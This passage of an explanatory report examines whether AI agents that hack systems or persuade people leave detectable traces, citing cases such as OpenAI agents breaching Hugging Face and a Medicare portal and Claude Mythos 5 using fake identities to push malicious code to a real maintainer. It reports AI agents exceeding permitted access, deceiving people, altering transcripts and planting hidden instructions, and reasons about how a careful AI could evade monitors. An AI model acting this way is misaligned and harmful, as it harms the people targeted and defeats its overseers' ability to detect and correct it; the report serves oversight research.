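In September, the Australian government and OpenAI still disagreed about what the agent had done. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's statement that the agent had accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI said that it had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that the agent had written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining when Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) appeared. Neither side had found evidence that the agent reached anyone's personal records.

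### Confirmed and probable links

OpenAI has accepted responsibility for the intrusion at Hugging Face, the wiki messages and the access to the Medicare portal. Linking the other incidents to OpenAI depends on inference. Cable and colleagues connect the attempts on Data USA and the Australian health institute to the wiki agents through shared targets, methods and timing. In the Department of Education case, more than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and nearly all of those requests matched one question in a published web search test. This match makes a hoax unlikely, although anyone could have typed the tag. The researchers do not confidently attribute similar attempts on Canada's national archive to OpenAI.

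| Activity | Began | Recognised | Approximate lag | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July, by the victim | 2.5 days | Confirmed |
| Access to the Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August, by OpenAI | 8 weeks | Confirmed |
| Messages on a public wiki | 24 May | Early September, by outsiders | 15 weeks | Confirmed |
| Requests to the US Department of Education | 17 June | By 25 September, by outsiders | 14 weeks | Probable |
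| Attempt on Data USA | 28 May | By 23 September, by outsiders | 17 weeks | Probable |
| Attempt on the University of New Mexico | 25 May | By 23 September, by outsiders | 17 weeks | Possible |
| Attempts on Canada's national archive | 28 May | By 30 September, by outsiders | 18 weeks | Possible |

The lags for outsiders count the time until they published or told the target, so they may have recognised the activity somewhat earlier. OpenAI may also have known about some of it before the outsiders did.

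The most recent activity is among the least certain. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, reports that Transluce found signs that agents tried and failed to break into a cryptocurrency exchange and trade there in September. If these were OpenAI's agents, they were active after the company announced stricter controls on 18 August, and were trying to combine intrusion with trading.

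### A noisy trail and a quiet one

These cases support the view that AI agents leave plenty of evidence when they take access they should not have. The agents sent tens of thousands of messages and crashed one of their developer's servers, and some of their activity sat on public websites for months before anyone recognised it. The main failures were human, and organisations can fix them. OpenAI now has AI systems monitoring its agents' reasoning and expects staff to pause an activity if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. It says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI improved the system after seeing that attack, so it may not work as well against the next one. But a faster response is possible, since the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) contained an incident of its own that July within about an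 hour of discovering it.

However, the agents were not trying to hide from people. Outsiders now know so much about what happened largely because the agents wrote down what they were doing and why. An AI that wanted to avoid human attention could send far fewer requests and keep its plans out of its written reasoning. The attempts to alter transcripts show that agents will work hard to mislead a reader when they believe one is checking. If it took months for anyone to recognise agents this careless, the same watchers would probably have taken longer to find a careful one.

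The agents would have left less evidence if they had not shared discoveries on a board that anyone with access to the server could read, but they would also have been less capable. Wijk and colleagues found that sharing these discoveries let the group reach milestones that individual agents probably could not have reached alone. This tradeoff will offer less protection if a single future model can do what hundreds of agents did together.

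Much of the surviving evidence was also held by third parties, such as Hugging Face, a link-scanning service and a Portuguese archive. The agents could not easily edit those copies. But Transluce could study only public scans, and it warns that successful attempts may have gone through private ones. An agent that cared whether people were watching would have had a reason to use private scans.

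## Persuading many people: traces spread across a public

Payments and logins leave records in known places, but evidence of mass persuasion is scattered. An AI might try to persuade voters to oppose a law that would restrict it, or to trust a politician who would give it more freedom. If it hid its role, this would be an influence operation, a coordinated attempt to shift opinion or behaviour while concealing who is behind it.

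### What a campaign leaves behind

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in late 2025, people in several countries, including Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, used ChatGPT to defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. A set of Facebook pages posing as Argentinian news outlets were registered within two days in October, and Facebook listed managers for some of them in those three countries. OpenAI had the operators' prompts and matched ChatGPT's output to comments on Facebook, YouTube and news sites. One published article was almost identical to ChatGPT's version, but someone had removed the long dashes, apparently to disguise its origin.

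Nobody held all of this evidence. A Facebook user could see where a page's managers were but not what they had typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI could read the prompts but could not confirm how some of the articles got onto regional news sites.

| Trace | Who can see it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts, comments and articles | Anyone, until someone deletes them | The message and how often it recurs |
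| Posts in closed groups | Members, and usually the platform | The message, to a smaller audience |
| Sign-up dates, network addresses and devices | The platform, or police with a legal order | Whether one operator runs many accounts |
| Patterns of timing and wording | The platform, and researchers who can collect enough posts | Coordination between accounts |
| Chats with an AI model | The AI company, if the operator uses its service | Plans, drafts and internal reports |
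| Shifts in opinion | Pollsters and their readers | Whether views changed, but not why |

Account and device data are often the strongest evidence. If 200 supposedly unrelated people all log in from the same three phones, the platform has strong evidence of coordination even without reading their posts. Outsiders can't see the login data, so to them the accounts look like 200 people who agree with one another.

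### Lawful speech and missing victims

An ordinary citizen could legally do most of what an influence operation does. People may argue for a policy, repeat a slogan and, in many countries, use a false name online. Platforms usually forbid networks of fake accounts, but breaking a platform's rules is rarely a crime.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign probably run by a Chinese company with provincial government clients. Its accounts posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They linked to genuine news stories, and many real Americans have the same complaint. A reader could not have identified the campaign from the text of a single post, because the posts deceived people by hiding who wrote them.

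Bybit noticed the theft of its cryptocurrency within hours, but someone who reads a persuasive comment and changes their mind has lost nothing they could report, and will probably think of the new opinion as their own. Harassment campaigns are an exception, since their targets know about them and often complain. When a campaign only nudges people, the harm is the sum of many small shifts, each of which looks ordinary.

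### Measuring a shift in opinion

A survey can add up those small shifts, but it needs a lot of people. Suppose support for a law regulating AI stands at 50%, and a campaign lowers it to 48%. A pollster interviews one random sample before the campaign and another afterwards. By the usual standards, the survey should have an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of this size, and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of people needed in each wave is then

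n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of support, 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and 0.84 from the 80% one. With 0.50 and 0.48, n is about 9,800.

An ordinary poll of 1,000 people could reliably detect a shift only if it were about 6 points or more. Halving the shift quadruples the sample needed, so detecting a 1-point shift would take about 39,000 people per wave. Interviewing the same people twice is more efficient, since most of them will not have changed their minds. If the correlation between their first and second answers were 0.8, about 2,000 people would be enough to detect a 2-point shift. But some would drop out, and other survey errors, such as those caused by certain kinds of people refusing to answer, can easily exceed 2 points.

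Even a perfect survey would not reveal why support fell, because a scandal, a recession or a lawful advertising campaign could lower it by the same 2 points. To isolate the effect of a covert campaign, researchers would need to know who had seen it and compare them with similar people who had not. They have done this for a few past operations. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of what Russia's Internet Research Agency posted there in its 2016 operation, and that a study found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. But researchers can do this kind of work only after somebody has identified the accounts.

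### The University of Zurich experiment

Change My View is a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue with it, and award a "delta" to any comment that shifts their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly tested AI-written comments on members.

The researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a largely automated process. Each post went at random to one of three versions of the system. The first used only the post, and the second also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model inferred from their posting history. The third was a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past. The system drafted 16 replies, chose one by knockout tournament and posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher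 checked every comment for harmful content.

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, of which 478 remained after the researchers discarded those that had later disappeared. The version that saw only the post earned a delta 17% of the time and the personalised version 18%, compared with 9% for the version trained on old comments and 3% for human commenters. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts wrote 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas in total.

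These rates may overstate the AI's persuasiveness, because the researchers dropped more than half the posts and a delta doesn't show that the change of view lasted. The researchers also report that no user raised a concern that AI had written the comments, although the forum bans undisclosed AI text and its members read arguments closely. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some accounts had invented personal histories, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

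The experiment became known because the researchers told the forum's moderators about it after it ended, as they had planned. The moderators told the members on 26 April 2025 and listed 13 accounts. They said Reddit had already removed some others, so the company may have seen signs that its users could not. An AI running the same operation would have had no reason to disclose it, and at about 15 comments a day the operation might have continued for years.

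### How large a campaign would have to be

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) gives the best estimates of how far AI can shift political opinions. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 AI models and rated it again. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people 11.8 points further than a control group. GPT-4.5 moved them 10.5 points and Grok-3 9.1. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Reading a 200-word message from an AI moved people about 7 points.

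In a follow-up a month later, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since found that AI can beat expert human persuaders in written conversation, so newer models may do better.

For a rough estimate of a campaign's footprint, suppose a country has 10 million voters, and each conversation moves a voter by 10 points, of which 4 remain after a month. To shift average agreement by 2 points a month later, an AI would have to talk to half the electorate. Those five million nine-minute conversations would take 750,000 hours of people's time. This is only loosely comparable with the survey example, because average agreement is not the same as the percentage who support a law. The real footprint would probably be larger, because participants in the experiment were paid, whereas voters can ignore a stranger's message.

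If the AI spread these conversations across 1,000 accounts over one month, each account would hold about 170 a day, which a platform ought to notice. With 100,000 accounts, each would hold fewer than two a day, but the AI would first have to create or buy that many convincing accounts.

Swinging a close vote would require a much smaller shift in opinion. Shifting average agreement by 0.2 points would take 500,000 conversations, a tenth as many as before, but a survey would need about 980,000 people per wave to detect it, a hundred times as many as before. A smaller shift therefore leaves proportionally less evidence with platforms, but the difficulty of detecting it in opinion polls grows much faster.

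Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the models were most persuasive when they filled their arguments with factual claims, and that the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when prompted to argue this way. A campaign like this would therefore leave many false statements for fact-checkers to find, if they ever saw the conversations.

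An AI company might not have records of those conversations either, because a model small enough to run on a laptop can be persuasive. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect of one such freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o.

### How investigators catch influence operations

Investigators usually begin with one small oddity and work outwards, as FireEye did with an unfamiliar phone. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel, led investigators to a much larger operation. An article on the institute's website referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light where a German would have said *Ampel*. Of 36 articles investigators sampled, 34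 were copies of other people's work. The website dated from February 2025, about eighteen months before OpenAI exposed it. It stayed online and kept posting afterwards, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

Timing also exposes operators. In the network that included the tariff campaign described in OpenAI's June report, several X accounts created in late 2025, with few or no followers, quoted the same post by a stranger within a few hours of one another. X suspended them without OpenAI's help. In another case, a tip from Meta led OpenAI to a ChatGPT user writing pro-Russian articles for African news sites under the name of a Norwegian-trained academic who doesn't seem to exist.

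OpenAI rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for messages that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for those that prompt a government response or violence. The ratings measure how far messages spread, not whether they changed anyone's mind.

| Operation and date of report | Audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts about technology and tariffs (June 2026) | Little or no engagement | 1 |
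| International Burke Institute (August 2026) | Few views for most posts, but 10,000–20,000 followers for a typical Telegram channel | Low 3 |
| Russian content farm linked to the Rybar network (February 2026) | Between 57 and more than 150,000 views for posts from one batch | High 3 |
| Defence of Rudnev in Argentina (February 2026) | A few hundred followers per page, plus articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
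| Russian research centre in Latin America (October 2026) | Stories that operators said news outlets had picked up | 5 |

One prompt at the content farm produced a batch of posts. The post with the most views came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the one with the fewest came from an account with 827. Good writing alone did not win an audience, so an AI would have to build a following over time, buy an established account or hire somebody who already had one, and each of these would leave further evidence.

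The last operation in the table was the first that OpenAI had rated at level 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Its operators ran a "Social Research Center" through an invented person. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local employees did much of the research and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Someone checking whether the operation's articles were AI-written would often have found human work. The Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed the same day used seven fake Western journalists and almost 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

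The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. OpenAI had uncovered a Chinese programme through similar reports. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month, and the model refused. About two weeks later, he asked it to polish a status report showing that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. His reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. He also reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

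So two of OpenAI's biggest discoveries depended on human officials doing paperwork for their superiors. An AI acting for itself would have no superiors to report to and little reason to describe its plans to another company's chatbot. Its developer might have its written reasoning, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion, but only for the time the AI ran on the developer's servers.

AI companies can also catch some human operations before they begin. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO reports that nine of them were influence operations. Anthropic said that "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built". This is the earliest warning available on the persuasion route, but it again depends on the operator using an AI company's model.

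All of these operations were detected, and most had small audiences. A successful operation might never appear in a threat report, so these cases don't show that influence operations generally fail. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) takes the more cautious view that AI increases the quantity and quality of these campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question.

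### AI swarms

In a January 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues, including Nick Bostrom, expect much harder cases. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone, and adapt to how people respond. Such a swarm works across platforms and needs little human supervision.

Detectors of fake networks generally look for accounts that are too similar to be independent. Suppose each account shares 20 links a month from a pool of 10,000. Two unrelated accounts would have 20 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.04 links in common on average, so a pair with ten in common would deserve a closer look. A swarm could give each account its own hobbies, slang and posting hours, which would reduce the overlap almost to chance.

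However, the swarm can't vary everything, because its accounts all have to push opinion in the same direction. Schroeder and colleagues suggest watching for groups of accounts whose views gradually converge, and testing detectors on simulated swarms in advance. They concede that a swarm could learn to imitate a genuine grassroots movement. Such detectors would also flag real movements, whose members share links and arguments at the same time because they talk to one another.

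Users' suspicions are not much help in detecting bots. After strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, viral posts claimed that Russian bots supporting Western populist parties had fallen silent. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline. Some operators may want people to find their fake accounts, since widespread suspicion of bots makes it easier to dismiss real people.

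Platforms have the best data for finding a swarm but little incentive to look for one. Schroeder and colleagues note that fake accounts raise the activity figures that attract advertisers. Users who can't recognise a sophisticated bot also won't leave because of it.

### Who can still look

Since 2023, outsiders have lost several of their best ways to check for influence operations. X ended free access to its data that year. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers had used to follow how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement requires an application and excludes most commercial newsrooms. The Stanford Internet Observatory, one of the best-known academic teams investigating influence operations, largely wound down in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional inquiries.

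In the European Union, by contrast, the Digital Services Act has let approved researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms since October 2025, provided they are studying risks to the EU, such as threats to elections. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The US government has closed most of the teams that looked for foreign influence operations:

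- The State Department's Global Engagement Center shut in December 2024, after Congress did not renew its mandate, and the smaller office that replaced it closed in April 2025.
- The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025.
- The cybersecurity agency CISA stopped its work on election disinformation the same month.
- The Director of National Intelligence announced deep cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center in August 2025.

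Officials argued that such work had led to the suppression of Americans' lawful speech. Searching for covert political campaigns does conflict with protecting free speech, because a government can't do it without monitoring a great deal of honest political argument. France still has a dedicated agency, Viginum, which looks for foreign interference online and publishes its findings.

As a result, the public relies more on what companies choose to disclose, and companies have interests of their own. OpenAI's June report, for example, was about campaigns against OpenAI and the data centres it needs. The report's evidence may be sound, but few outsiders can check the prompts.

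### Whether mass persuasion can be invisible

A mass persuasion campaign must be public to work. An AI can't change millions of minds without showing messages to millions of people, and some of them will copy the messages, complain or call them fake. Users already do this with covert operations. Michigan Public (2024) reported that such operations received little genuine engagement in 2024, and that some of it came from users pointing out that the posts were fake.

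This argument gives good reason to think that a mass campaign will leave traces, but less reason to think that anybody will recognise them. Every comment in the Zurich experiment was public, and its readers still didn't realise what they were looking at. Once someone knows which accounts to examine, they can use the public posts to reconstruct a campaign months later. That could help people resist the next campaign, but it would be too late if the first had already decided an election.

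A misaligned model could also reach millions of people without posting anything in public. If it were the chatbot they already consulted, it could slant its answers a little in each private conversation, and it would need no fake accounts or followers. The five million conversations in the earlier example would be a small share of a popular chatbot's traffic.

Outsiders could test for this by asking the chatbot the same political questions every week and comparing the answers, although a model that detected the tests might answer them neutrally. The transcripts would be the best evidence. The developer would have most of them in one place, so they would be much easier to start investigating than posts scattered over a dozen platforms. But its staff would have to suspect their own product before they examined the transcripts for this purpose.

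## Persuading a few people: messages and witnesses

An AI might not need to shift public opinion if it could persuade one official, engineer or executive. Suppose it is trying to get more processors from a cloud company, where an engineer can raise a customer's limit. Posing as the customer's technical director, it sends the engineer a dozen messages over a month and calls twice, and the engineer raises the limit.

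Persuading a few people leaves much less evidence than an influence operation, because there are no networks of accounts to compare and no audience to complain. The messages are in two mailboxes. Phone company records show when the calls took place but usually not what anyone said. The cloud company's log shows an authorized engineer raising a limit, which engineers do every day. But the engineer remembers the exchange and might mention it to a colleague without being asked.

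### Accomplices who know and helpers who don't

Someone who knows they are working for an AI could expose it in one sentence, but they may have good reasons to stay silent, such as money, fear of prosecution or sympathy with its aims. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off for 22 years without telling his handlers his name. The FBI identified him in late 2000 after paying a former KGB officer about $7 million for the KGB's file on its anonymous source, which included a recording of his voice. An AI working alone would have no colleague who could sell its files.

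Someone who helps an AI without knowing it has nothing to confess. The TaskRabbit worker who solved a CAPTCHA for GPT-4, for example, could honestly have told an investigator that the customer had poor eyesight. Such a helper may still be an excellent witness once an investigator asks the right question, because they have no reason to delete the messages or lie about them.

In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters HK$200 million (about US$25 million) after a video call with deepfakes of the finance director and other colleagues. The employee had doubted the first message, but the call was convincing. The employee discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. The engineer in the invented example might never have a reason to check, since the customer would keep paying for its processors.

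Deceiving people is also safer for an AI than recruiting them, because a recruiter has to ask for help before knowing whether the person will agree. Suppose that one person in five agrees to help an AI, and that three in ten of those who refuse report the approach. Finding one accomplice then takes five attempts on average, and with four refusals, the chance that at least one person reports the AI is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If the AI instead disguises its aim as an ordinary request, the people who refuse have little to report beyond an odd customer.

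### How long a group keeps a secret

For accomplices who do know, the physicist Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a rough way to estimate how soon one of them will talk. He built his model to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. Each of N people who share a secret has a small chance p of giving it away in any year, deliberately or by accident, and a single leak is enough to expose everyone. The expected number of exposures per year is

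φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

and the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ).

Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders exposed: PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and unreliable forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. PRISM gave the lowest estimate, about 4 in a million per person per year, and the FBI case gave the highest, about 245 in a million.

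| People who know | Exposed within five years at the lowest p | Exposed within five years at the highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |

Even at the highest value of p, five accomplices would almost certainly keep the secret for five years. But the estimates of p have serious problems, some of which bias them upward and others downward.

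Grimes could study only exposed conspiracies, and he accepts that this may make p too high. If one in ten secrets like PRISM came out within six years, instead of the half he assumed, p would be about a seventh as large. But he also counted all 30,000 NSA staff as knowing the secret, although most probably knew nothing about it. If only 300 knew, p would be a hundred times higher. He overcounted on purpose to favor the conspiracy theories, so his lowest figure is a poor estimate of how well a real group would keep quiet.

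His own cases also cast doubt on the assumption that one leak is enough. People raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it continued until 1972. Between 1992 and 1997, the FBI chemist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors, who ignored them. Someone who reported that an AI had tried to recruit them might well be ignored too.

The model also assumes that leaks are independent and equally likely every year, whereas real accomplices quarrel, get arrested or panic when somebody else talks. The original formula was wrong for groups whose size changed, because it let the chance that a secret had already come out fall as conspirators died. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction*, and the results for groups of constant size still stand.

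The model's most important limit for an AI is that N counts only people who know about the deception. If an AI's thousand helpers all believed they were working for a human, N would be zero, and so would the model's estimate of the chance of exposure from within. Outsiders might still discover the deception, but Grimes left them out of his calculation.

### The pressure on XZ Utils

The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 began with persuasion. XZ Utils is a compression tool that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements to the project's public mailing list.

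The following spring, complaints about slow progress began appearing on the list under two other names, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens. Kumar wrote that nothing would improve until there was a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems, and that Jia Tan had been helping him outside the list and might take on a bigger role. By early 2023, Jia Tan could change the code directly. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor, which would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on many Linux servers.

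A few weeks later, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing database software when he noticed that logins took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024, two years and five months after Jia Tan's first contribution. The backdoor had mostly reached test versions of Linux, so few organisations had to remove it from working servers.

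People reread the mailing list only after that, and recognised the complaints as a probable pressure campaign. Anyone could have read them in 2022, and Collin had, but volunteer maintainers often hear from impatient users, so these seemed ordinary. Although Collin was an honest witness and the messages survived, nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the same people were behind all three names. There is no evidence that an AI was involved.

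People found the backdoor because of the slow login, and then went back to the messages. If the new maintainer had wanted only influence over the project and never added malicious code, there would have been no technical fault to find.

### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

In July 2026, an AI tried something similar over a few days. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test in which seven models tried to retrieve protected data from simulated networks across 122 runs. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the models' full abilities. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted.

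In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried the permitted methods and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then concluded that its target got software from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and chose a project there whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted a malicious change, emailed the maintainer to urge approval, researched the people behind the project and created several fake identities to add pressure. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called it an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to add it again. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

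Each party saw a different part of this:

- **The maintainer** could see the proposed code, the comments and the emails, but had no direct view of the AI behind them.
- **Other developers** could see the public part of the discussion. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.
- **GitHub** could see what the accounts did on its site. The agent used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around some of the site's restrictions.
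- **AISI** had the full transcript, including the model's written reasoning, but no monitoring designed to watch the run as it happened.
- **Anthropic** later analysed the transcripts, and agreed with AISI on which staff could read them without redactions.

The people whom Mythos 5 was trying to persuade stopped the attack without needing to know that an AI was behind it. AISI, which could identify the AI, learned of the attack when its security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began. Data was leaving a test machine through Tor. Staff reviewed the agent's activity and found the malicious code on GitHub. AISI then worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted.

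If Mythos 5 had been running on its own rented servers, nobody at AISI would have seen the traffic or been able to tell the maintainer who had written the emails. The maintainer would have remembered some pushy strangers with bad code, and GitHub would have had some suspicious accounts to close. That evidence is enough to block an attack, but far from enough to warn anyone that an AI is seeking power.

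### What the model's reasoning could prove

The transcript also gave investigators something close to testimony from the AI, as Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether a belief that these people weren't real explained the attack. They restarted the task just before the model submitted its malicious code, replaced the real internet with simulated replies, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person.

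With all 16 added, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample the researchers observed. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 samples. The researchers think the model was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it continue with the task. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

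Järviniemi and colleagues say that access to the model's reasoning was crucial to understanding the incident, but they can't verify that the reasoning was faithful. They also note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Searching transcripts for thoughts about harm would also miss many attacks. Across the models that attacked in these replays, the share of attacking runs with any explicit reasoning about harming real people or systems ranged from 11% to 57%.

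Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) likewise reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. The company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). It suggests that better training may explain why newer models attack less, but AISI's researchers can't rule out that newer models are better at recognising a test. In their 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of samples and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%, but Mythos 5.1 was also much more likely to suspect that the scenario was testing its alignment.

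Mythos 5 also tried to persuade other AI systems by planting hidden instructions where it expected automated coding assistants to read and follow them. Unlike a person, who may remember a strange request for years, a coding assistant may keep nothing after the session ends. As companies hand more code review to AI, an attack like this could succeed without any human witness and leave only whatever log the assistant's owner chose to keep.

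### Transcripts that users choose to share

Some people do tell others when an AI behaves strangely. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, collects conversations with AI systems that users post publicly. It found 698 incidents, about four in every thousand transcripts, and the monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the collection period, which ended in March 2026.

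This rise doesn't show that AI systems became almost five times as likely to misbehave. If twice as many people were using AI agents by the end, and each was 2.45 times as likely to post about a problem, the count would rise 4.9-fold even if the agents behaved the same as before. People also tend to post what is funny or alarming. They may leave out the instruction that prompted a strange reply, or invent the whole exchange, and an outsider usually can't check a post against the AI company's logs.

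Shared transcripts are better evidence that a behaviour exists than of how common it is. A single authentic example shows that an AI deceived a user outside a laboratory, and people can find one without a company's permission. Bollinger and colleagues rated this kind of evidence highly, but their expert adviser came from the Centre, so the rating is not fully independent.

The main weakness is that users can report only what they notice. If an AI successfully manipulates someone, that person sees an ordinary conversation and has no reason to post it. Someone who received emails from an AI using a human name wouldn't know they had an AI transcript to share. The collection is therefore likely to contain mostly clumsy deception by people's own assistants. If AI systems became better at manipulation, the number of reports could fall.

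### Who may read a private conversation

Most private messages never reach a public collection, and who can read them depends on how people sent them. Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, so only the participants' devices can decode the messages, and the companies have no readable copy to hand over. Participants can also set messages to delete themselves. Ordinary email providers hold readable copies, as do employers, who can usually read work accounts under their own policies, although European privacy law restricts this more than US law does.

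In the US, police generally need a warrant to get the contents of emails or chats from a provider. A judge must find probable cause to believe that the records contain evidence of a crime before issuing one. While investigators prepare the application, they can require the provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and they can extend this once. A provider may also volunteer messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury.

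A participant in a private conversation can usually show their own messages to anyone without a warrant, so a willing witness is often the quickest way to get them. If the conversation is encrypted, a witness may be the only way short of seizing or hacking a device. But a witness who doesn't know anything is wrong won't offer the messages, and an accomplice may delete them.

Chats with a commercial AI model leave another copy with the company that runs it. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it. In 2025, during a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and others, a US court ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have erased. In January 2026, a judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Courts can therefore order companies to hand over private chat records on a very large scale,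 but they did so here because somebody had already sued.

Companies can search their own records far more easily. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. The scan had missed some relevant transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. By the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had scanned around 40,000 of its own older transcripts.

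These searches show that AI can now read far more text than any team of investigators. But the sources Anthropic lists are records of testing, training and agents' work, and it was looking for something specific, a connection to the internet. Searching customers' conversations for manipulation would be much harder, because an honest argument and a manipulative one can use the same words. It would also mean reading the private conversations of millions of people who had done nothing wrong. Police would need evidence of a crime before they could ask for a particular conversation, and an engineer raising a paying customer's limit would not be evidence of one.

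## Quiet ways of gaining resources and what they still reveal

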